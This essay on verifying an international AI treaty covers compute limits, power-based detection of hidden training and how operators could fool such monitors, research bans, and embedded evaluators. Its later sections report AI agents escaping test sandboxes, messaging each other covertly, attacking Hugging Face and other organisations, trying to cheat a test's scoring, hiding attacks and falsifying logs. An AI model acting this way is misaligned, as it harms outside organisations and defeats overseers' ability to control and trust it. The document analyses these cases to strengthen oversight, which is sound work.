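Some of the rule's details would be useful in a treaty. It adds together the capacity of linked data centres that share workloads, so a company can't stay under the threshold by spreading its work around. It also covers chips already installed in a data centre if the owner later rents them to a restricted customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited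 use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chip factories also need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the company that designed them has approved or authorised status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

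The US export controls also have weaknesses. BIS barred exports to third countries "for" Chinese companies in October 2023 but took three more years to cover rented computing power explicitly. WilmerHale describes a split between US agencies over whether to issue a rule on rented computing power, and doubts about whether the law gives BIS this much authority. Because the rule exempts recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, enforcing it requires finding out what a customer is running on the rented chips, and customer records alone can't show that.

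Washington also imposed these controls without China's agreement, which it could do because other countries depend on American technology. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Days later, Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen and pledged closer cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The rule is good evidence that a chip supplier can impose conditions on distant buyers. But it provides little evidence about whether two rivals would open their data centres to each other, and controls designed to keep one of them behind may make that harder.

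### Telling training from inference

The draft treaty would allow people to keep using existing models. Inspectors at a declared site would therefore have to check that its chips were running those models and not training new ones.

Inspectors would start with records in which the operator declares every job the site's chips have run. They would rerun a sample to check that the declarations were true, then work out whether the unexplained time was enough for a banned run. This would be difficult at a large site. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours in 8-bit arithmetic, while 10,000 H100s provide nearly 88 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of that time to rule out a single banned run. Reruns also require a data centre that both governments trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

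A simpler method is to slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model that answers questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. They consider this especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and inspectors would not have to see any code. But a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, so enforcing the draft treaty would require smaller groups or additional checks by inspectors.

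Monitoring built into the chips could reduce the need for visits. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. It would sign each answer with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Another design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip to record its activity or control which other chips it can communicate with. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress toward on-chip mechanisms and expected versions robust enough for use between rival states to take another two to five years.

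Power monitoring made more visible progress in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98% accuracy from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and memory use. Their method adds no overhead, but the readings come from hardware that the operator controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured the current in a chip's power cables with an external probe and reached 97% accuracy. Both methods did worse when the operator disguised the training. When the operator diluted a light form of fine-tuning, detection fell to 43% in the first study and to between 48% and 88% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp raised it to at least 98% by adding a test that looks for each update to the model's weights.

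These methods learn from examples of training, so an operator may invent a disguise that the examples don't include. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that instead compares the current a chip draws with recordings from permitted work and flags anything that looks different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference jobs, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

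Kimpson also found that an operator could defeat the monitor by secretly running some training while inspectors recorded what permitted work looks like. About 90 seconds of training, added to 28 minutes of recordings, was enough to make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training. The monitor raised no alarms on permitted work and still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with a known example would have thought it was working. Inspectors would therefore need complete control of the chips while they made the first recordings. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted the disguise to the monitor.

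A treaty inspector is more likely to have a power meter on the whole building than a probe on every chip. Such a meter might detect training because, about once a second, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this signal and built a detector that follows its rhythm as it drifts. The detector caught at least 96% of training that the operator made no attempt to hide. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector, concealing up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs.

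This disguise also makes training less efficient. In small experiments, a model needed 93% to 267% more computation to learn as much. That is a deterrent, but if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, 7 to 14 months of progress would offset the extra computation. The study used no measurements from a data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

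Cryptography could one day provide stronger evidence by letting an operator prove that it ran a declared job correctly without revealing the data. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that cuts the time for a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The method covers only inference, and a proof about one job doesn't show what other chips were doing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures the overhead of proofs for inference and small training jobs, and lists seven problems that researchers still have to solve before such proofs are practical.

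*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several verification methods together, since each has gaps. It describes six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If three independent layers each missed 30% of violations, all three together would miss less than 3%. But a government planning a violation would try to defeat all the layers at once, so they might fail together. Baker and colleagues say that states could "eventually" verify an agreement this way, once research has made significant progress.

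Until then, the draft treaty relies on a crude rule that owners must switch off a group of chips if inspectors can't tell what it is doing. The draft is more flexible about military and intelligence sites, where inspectors might get less physical access and rely more on automated monitoring. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would weaken inspection at the sites where a government could most easily hide a project.

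### Training spread across many sites

A developer could split a training run across many small sites instead of using a large one. One hundred groups of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, and each group would be small enough to escape monitoring. Together they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if the connections between them were perfect. Even if slow connections wasted 90% of the chips' capacity, the run would take about ten weeks.

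The draft treaty forbids splitting a large training run across unmonitored groups of chips. It treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections between them or work on the same job. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored group, which makes it harder to train a large model across several of them. But inspectors would still have to discover that the groups were working together, and they would not know about groups that nobody had to declare. Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, checks of chip sales and a ban on research into better methods of distributed training. Scher and Thiergart expect covert developers to train this way because large sites would be monitored, and they suggest that inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centres.

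### How better algorithms erode the limits

A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, which is 500 times the draft's limit and would occupy 100,000 H100s for about two months. If the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of g every year, a permitted run can produce an equally capable model after log 500 ÷ log g years.

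| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 3.5 |
| 10 times | 2.7 |
| 16 times | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 1.5 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from past trends. At the tenfold rate that Cunningham and colleagues mention, the limit would become ineffective in less than three years, and building a working inspection system could take most of that time.

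The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken too. With a threefold improvement each year, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

The coalition could respond by lowering its thresholds, and the draft lets its technical staff do this immediately in an emergency. To keep up with threefold yearly progress, the threshold for the ban would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about four years. Inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller clusters, which are the hardest for them to find. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, equal to roughly two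 years of normal progress. An inspectorate that adjusted its limits every year could miss a jump like that until someone had already used it.

This is why the draft also restricts research. If researchers stopped finding better algorithms, the thresholds would remain effective for much longer. If they continued in secret, chip limits would only delay superintelligence, though a delay of several years could still be valuable.

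### Inference and software-only acceleration

The draft treaty mostly restricts how people make models and leaves them free to use existing ones. Scher and colleagues justified this by saying that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable of advancing the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. That is much harder to assume now that AI systems do about a quarter of Anthropic's research.

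AI systems that do research run on inference, so monitoring that detects only training would miss thousands of copies of a model searching for better algorithms. Inspectors would need to know what the copies were working on. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than detecting training and warn that it might become impossible, so they want governments to stop development before AI can do much of its own research. This advice is less useful if governments start negotiating after AI has reached that point.

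The training limits also don't cover improvements made without new training, such as writing better prompts or using more computation to answer each question. The draft treaty leaves prompting out of its list of methods for creating frontier models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gains from using more computation to answer questions may be an early sign that large training runs are becoming less important, and they say the treaty would work best if governments adopted it soon.

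Chip controls could still slow software-only acceleration. When automated researchers discover a better training method, someone has to train a new model to benefit from it, and limits on training would keep that run small. Switching off half of a company's chips would roughly halve the number of automated researchers it could run. These measures would give inspectors more time, although they wouldn't stop algorithms from improving.

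Destroying the chips would go further. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country without AI chips or the factories to make them might need a decade or more to rebuild both, which would give other countries plenty of time to intervene. They decided against destroying the chips because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they believed inspectors could verify what the remaining chips were doing. The 2026 tests support that belief for some kinds of training, but none examined whether inspectors could distinguish an AI doing forbidden research from one answering customers.

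## Restricting and checking research on algorithms

Researchers can often find better algorithms without large numbers of chips, which makes chip limits less effective at stopping self-improvement. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the hardware and computation used in the original experiments for 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100 chips, and the draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 unmonitored. The experiments that produced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the amount at which a developer would need permission.

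These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the innovations took more computing power than estimated. But researchers who were short of chips would probably waste fewer of them. The hardware needed for a typical innovation has been roughly doubling every year. If that continues, a typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and a secret team will have more trouble hiding its experiments.

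*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some new algorithms improve models even when computing power is low, and concludes that the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress. Scher and colleagues also worry that a few people might develop approaches to AI outside machine learning on ordinary computers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks governments would probably have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

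### Where the line might run

The draft treaty restricts four kinds of research:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- ways to train AI across many sites or to evade the treaty's limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would decide which research on algorithms to allow under monitoring and which to ban. States would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

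An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much broader. It restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models and all research on AI outside machine learning. The later wording would allow more harmless work, but officials would have to decide what counts as "significantly" or "dramatically".

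Suppose an engineer finds a way to run a model with half the memory. Customers get cheaper answers and safety researchers can afford more tests, but the same method might also make training cheaper. The earlier draft would restrict it. Under the later draft, someone would have to estimate how much it would save in training, perhaps before anyone had trained a model with it.

Safety research can advance AI capabilities too. Paul Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want. The method, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's training, also made language models far more useful, and Barnett's 2025 paper lists it among the sources of algorithmic progress. A ban on such methods could hold back the safety work that the pause was supposed to make time for, while an exemption for safety research could permit a lot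 of capability research.

### How inspectors might check

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, has since published a detailed plan for checking compliance with its research ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) assumes that an agreement like the draft is in force and that its members don't trust one another. The members would make "verification authorities" responsible for checking, for example a technical body with staff from several members. Scher considers the design of that body a political question and leaves it open.

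The plan also leaves open which research to ban. This is a serious gap because some enforcement methods work only if the rule is simple. Inspectors might be able to tell training from inference by how a chip behaves, but Scher accepts that most realistic definitions of banned research would be harder to enforce that way.

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project and perhaps secret data centres, a well-known AI company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups who continue their research out of conviction. Two things would help inspectors against all three. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips. The necessary skills are also rare. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred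 are critical. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people would be worth monitoring in total.

Making the research a crime would discourage most researchers. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate would also be a poor guide to secret government projects, because their staff would be protected by their own state.

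The plan lists 28 methods. Eight of them target secret projects:

- **Whistleblowers** could reveal that a project exists. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers' families, and rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.
- **Intelligence on known researchers and companies** could pick up suspicious hiring or chip rentals.
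- **Intelligence on unknown groups** could find projects that nobody suspected. This is harder than finding a weapons programme, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace.
- **Interviews** could show whether researchers had continued banned work.
- **Search warrants and inspections** could turn up notes and records of experiments.
- **Lie detectors** could suggest whom to investigate further, though scientists have not established that they are reliable.
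- **Sting operations** could catch people willing to join a secret project or rent chips to one.
- **Public orders from national leaders** to obey the ban would detect nothing themselves, but might make officials readier to report a violation.

The draft treaty would also monitor researchers' employment, so that inspectors could ask why a specialist had suddenly left a university for an obscure government institute. The earlier draft would track their whereabouts as well. Barnett's 2026 paper warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, but notes that a government would struggle to recruit many top researchers without anyone noticing.

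Some of these methods depend on the goodwill of the government under suspicion. A researcher's home state could supervise the interview to prevent mistreatment, but a scientist on a secret state project would be unlikely to confess in front of one of that state's officials. The draft treaty gives a government 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors, but only after the treaty's Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The earlier draft required only a majority of a 15-member council.

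Companies that had declared themselves to inspectors would face another 12 methods.

| Method | What it could detect or prevent |
|---|---|
| AI review of code and research documents | New training algorithms |
| Resident auditors | Banned projects in a company's daily work |
| Monitoring software on work devices | Banned work on those devices |
| Secure workplaces without personal devices | Attempts to avoid the monitoring software |
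| Records that inspectors can request | Mismatches between records, computing jobs and products |
| Compliance statements from several employees | Violations that some employees would refuse to cover up |
| Registration of research plans | Accidental violations before the work starts |
| Review before publication | Banned results before they spread |
| Training in the rules | Violations through ignorance |
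| Independent tests of AI models | Unexplained gains in capability |
| Checks on chip-design software | Unauthorised work on better AI chips |
| Checks at chip factories | Chips based on banned research |

Inspectors could use five more methods on chips whose location they already know. They could monitor how the chips behave, check training data for banned improvements, read what AI models are doing, allow only approved models to run, or review the code of large training runs for unfamiliar algorithms. The code review is one of the most useful ideas in the plan, because a secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips and then need a large, monitored data centre to benefit from it. The review would not catch a team that also had a large hidden data centre.

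The remaining three methods are meant to keep violators from getting dangerous tools. Developers would avoid building AI that can do AI research, keep any such AI from spreading, and protect the algorithms and data they already have.

Scher is most confident in whistleblowers and intelligence gathering for finding secret projects, and in automated review of code and inference for monitoring known companies. But Scher ranks the methods informally and doesn't estimate how many violations they would catch. Several methods, especially those for checking chips, still need substantial research. Scher is unsure how easily states could verify a research ban.

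The evidence on whistleblowing is also thin. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. These cases show that some insiders will take risks to speak out, but they worked at or with well-known companies, and a scientist in a secret military project would have much more to fear. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that whistleblower programmes could make many other AI rules, including international agreements, more effective, but it finds only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing in any field.

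### When AI does the research

Whistleblowing works best when many people know a secret. Suppose each person who knows about a banned project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of at least one report that year is more than 99%. With 50 it is about 40%, and with ten it is less than 10%. The real decline could be steeper, since a government that needed only ten people would choose the ones it trusted most. Builders and chip suppliers would still know about the data centre, but they might not know what it was for.

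Even the remaining staff might know less about the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Researchers who don't know what their AI systems have produced are less likely to notice a problem, and so less likely to report it or describe it in an interview.

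Automation also creates new evidence. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that AI agents leave extensive logs, often including their written reasoning, and that companies can monitor agents continuously, which few people would accept for employees. They recommend that companies track how many human researchers they have and how they divide their computing power between uses. An inspector could use the same figures to challenge a company that claimed to have stopped its research but still devoted many chips to experiments.

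Scher's plan addresses part of this problem. Scher expects AI to do much or all AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. This would make oversight harder in one way, because AI systems are easier to copy and hide than people, but easier in another, because inspectors would face fewer legal objections to monitoring them. At declared sites, automated classifiers would read users' requests and the models' output and flag forbidden research. Companies already use such classifiers to catch other kinds of misuse.

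Users might still disguise the research, and running a model takes so few chips that inspectors would have to cover nearly every cluster. Allowing only approved models to run would also be difficult, because nobody can currently prove that a capable model is unable to do AI research.

The plan is much weaker against secret data centres, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Today a secret project needs both experts and chips, but if AI could do the research, the project would need only chips and a copy of the AI. Scher still recommends using whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to find these projects, but does not examine how much less whistleblowers would know if AI did the research.

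Scher would also try to keep anyone from building AI that can do the research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and capping scores on tests of AI research. Barnett's 2026 paper explains that governments could not easily reverse course if they acted too late, because a developer has no reliable way to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy of a model. The leading open models take up about one terabyte, so one could fit on sixteen H100s, which have about 1.3 terabytes of memory and which the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A group of chips that small could run far fewer automated researchers than a large company could, but a violator could set up many such groups.

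### Scientific freedom, secrecy and surveillance

In the United States, a research ban would probably be challenged in court. Banning the publication of AI research would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. It could be hard to show that the threat is immediate, because the treaty is meant to act years before the danger arrives.

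US law has precedents for and against restricting the publication of research. In the 1990s, an academic challenged the need for a government licence to publish his encryption software, and a federal court treated the software as speech. However, the case never reached the Supreme Court, and Mark and Scher expect weaker protection for commercial research. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled it.

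Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that the chip limits won't last without it. They hope to keep the ban narrow. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous genetic experiments. But the biologists gave up a small part of their field, whereas many AI researchers would have to give up their main work, possibly for decades.

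Companies and governments would worry that an inspector who read their code could pass it to a rival, which would spread the methods the treaty was trying to contain. Scher proposes an AI reviewer that reports only whether the code breaks the rules. Inspectors would then need to know that the reviewer had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Classified government research would be harder still to check, because even a state with no secret programme would have to convince its rivals that it had none.

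Governments could also use some of the plan's methods to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate research, as Scher warns. Scher and colleagues argue that the current path is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several states as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely without a treaty, and it does little to protect a scientist whose government already spies on its critics.

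If AI took over the research, inspectors would have less reason to monitor scientists and more reason to read what everyone asks AI to do, including private conversations and confidential business. Scher would have software read the requests and pass only suspicious ones to human reviewers, but the software would still have to scan ordinary requests to find the forbidden ones.

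## Inspecting AI developers from the inside

Many of the methods in Scher's plan, such as resident auditors and automated review of code, depend on having someone inside the company. That person could see research that leaves no trace in chip sales or power readings. A few developers began to let outsiders in during 2026. AI agents from several developers also broke into other organisations' computer systems that year. How long the break-ins went unnoticed gives a rough idea of how well inspection might work.

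### Why self-improvement would begin before a release

A company's own researchers can use a new model as soon as its training ends, while customers wait for safety tests and product work. The researchers also have the training code, the results of earlier experiments and enough chips to try new ideas. If AI systems start building better AI systems, they will probably do it first inside the company, before release. Something like this already happens under human direction. Hyperdimensional quotes OpenAI's statement that its staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to improve training and support the deployment of later versions.

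A developer may also prefer to keep its best research model to itself, since selling access would give rivals the same help. An internal model may run with fewer safeguards than a public one. The main model in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never intended to release. A law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it.

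### What an inspector would need

An inspector would need access to every capable model in the company, including unfinished ones, and permission to run experiments on them. Otherwise the company could show the inspector a well-behaved version and use a different one for research. The inspector would also need the agents' logs to check how much of the research AI does, rather than trust a figure like Anthropic's 26%.

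With advance notice of large training runs, the inspector would know when to expect the next model. If a run takes two months, an inspector notified at the start has two months to prepare tests, but one notified at the end has no time, because the new model can start work the same day.

Somebody must also be able to stop a run. The National Law Review suggests that companies require documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build its successor, and that they name a senior person with the authority to pause it. The US standards agency, NIST, already advises that development "should cease in a safe manner" when a system presents unacceptable risk, but its framework is voluntary. A company executive would also have to halt a project the company had spent heavily on. An outside inspector would find that easier, if the law required the company to obey.

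### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic began doing so in October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

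METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic is also creating an intermediate level for evaluators who see more than SecureBio and can publish without permission, but lack METR's employee-like access.

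Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits even to METR. The restriction on architecture, the internal design of a model, could matter a great deal for detecting self-improvement, because automated researchers might discover a better architecture, as human researchers did with the transformer. METR could still notice that models were improving unusually fast, as it did in November, but it might be unable to find out why.

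NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible. METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments. Without private interviews, evaluators would struggle to learn about problems that employees were afraid to raise in front of their managers.

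The companies also choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a company while doing other significant business with it.

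Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison exposes a weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that banks get whole teams of rotating examiners with decades of practice, while six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also have a regulator's legal powers. Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, and its announced terms cover access and publication but not the power to stop a training run.

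### What governments can inspect

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, in some cases before their release. It depends on developers for that early access, which the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving until 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. If the United States could deny early access to a close ally's inspectors, an international agency would need access rights that the developer's home government could not suspend.

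The European Commission has much stronger powers over companies that sell in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and tell a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP in training, which is ten times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training.

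However, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A model that never leaves the company may therefore be exempt, even if it is doing the company's research. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. That may be true of systems on sale in Europe, but it is doubtful for systems used only inside the company that built them.

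The California and New York laws cover loss of control over internal models, but they let developers choose the safeguards. Neither law provides for outside verification. Illinois's audit law does, but no American state has the power to send auditors to a laboratory in another country.

In February 2026, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional against imposing safety and security standards on AI developers for now. He doubted that policymakers could design such standards well and thought that trying would probably make safety worse. He also expected more advanced AI to change what standards could achieve and what they should require. He preferred to have private auditors, under public supervision, check whether companies follow their own plans. He noted that financial audits cost listed companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. These auditors could settle disputes like the one after the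 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, when people argued online about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety policy. They would help less if a company's plan was itself too weak.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It commits them to independent external auditors but has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has also opened an investigation of the industry.

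Almost all of this access is national or voluntary. The EU's powers cross borders, but they depend on developers wanting to sell in Europe. None of these arrangements would let the United States or China inspect the other's laboratories, and the incident channel that the two governments announced in September is only for exchanging messages.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two METR employees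 and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
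| 12 May | One left a message for other agents during training | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this date, an internal team saw messages and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | Some explored OpenAI's internal network | An alert led staff to the test, but they let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity crashed an internal service | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control and took the service offline |
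| 7–8 July | Some regained internet access on 8 July | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | | After Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19 July | Some took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert started an investigation |
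| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the breach and told the public a day later |

The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but a UN News article carried by Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), places it "between May and July". That longer period fits the wider events described in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which also covers the agents' behaviour during OpenAI's training and earlier tests. OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face access codes in May, but OpenAI found no evidence that the larger of those episodes, on 26 May, was connected with the July attack.

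Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in nine days after it began, and only because of a separate alert about OpenAI's own network. Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some access codes that OpenAI's agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while investigating the break-in.

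The delay was nine days by the measure most favourable to OpenAI, but one of its teams had seen unauthorised internet access about 55 days before the company made the connection. OpenAI says that the people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. It accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

### What an inspector might have caught

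A resident inspector who received every security alert would have had three chances to raise the alarm before the attack, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. It's less certain that the inspector would have used them, since OpenAI's own staff examined the activity in June and decided that the test could continue. Inspectors might have done better with the power to enforce a simple rule that any unauthorised internet access stops a test until someone outside the project has reviewed it.

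They could also have read a sample of the logs. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in July and 1,200 of them, or 4%, used the message board. A random sample of 100 logs would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of those agents. If only ten agents had been involved, as might happen early in such an episode, the chance would have been about 3%. Random checks are therefore likely to find misconduct only once it is widespread. Software that reads every log would do better, provided its designers know what to look for. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that cheating and forbidden communication had increased as training went on, but by then it had used what it learned from the attack to improve its search software.

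The logs were not entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, because agents had looked for ways to hide their cheating. An inspector would want a second record that the agents could not access.

Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Each of them would have had to read more than 70 a day to get through them all in that time. They relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

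OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators' remit also excluded the company's handling of the incident, including why it had taken so long to notice. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, although Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any redactions that were important to their conclusions. They also say that some of their editing decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

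### Other incidents, and how late they came to light

Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had left their test environments on three occasions and reached the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic already had the evidence in its own records, but only looked for it after another company's accident. It disclosed the incidents on 30 July, and the tests dated back to April, so the earliest incident may have gone unrecognised for about three months.

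In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Sol had shown more autonomy and deception than it had seen before. In the most serious case, Mythos attempted cyberattacks and then tried to hide them. A day later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during testing by an outside firm, Irregular. Outside testing does not remove the risk of an escape, and it needs supervision too.

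The longest well-dated delay involves a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent gained access to the portal on 18 June, but the Australian government did not learn of this until 10 September, 84 days later. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, the last four of the ten doublings would fit into that time.

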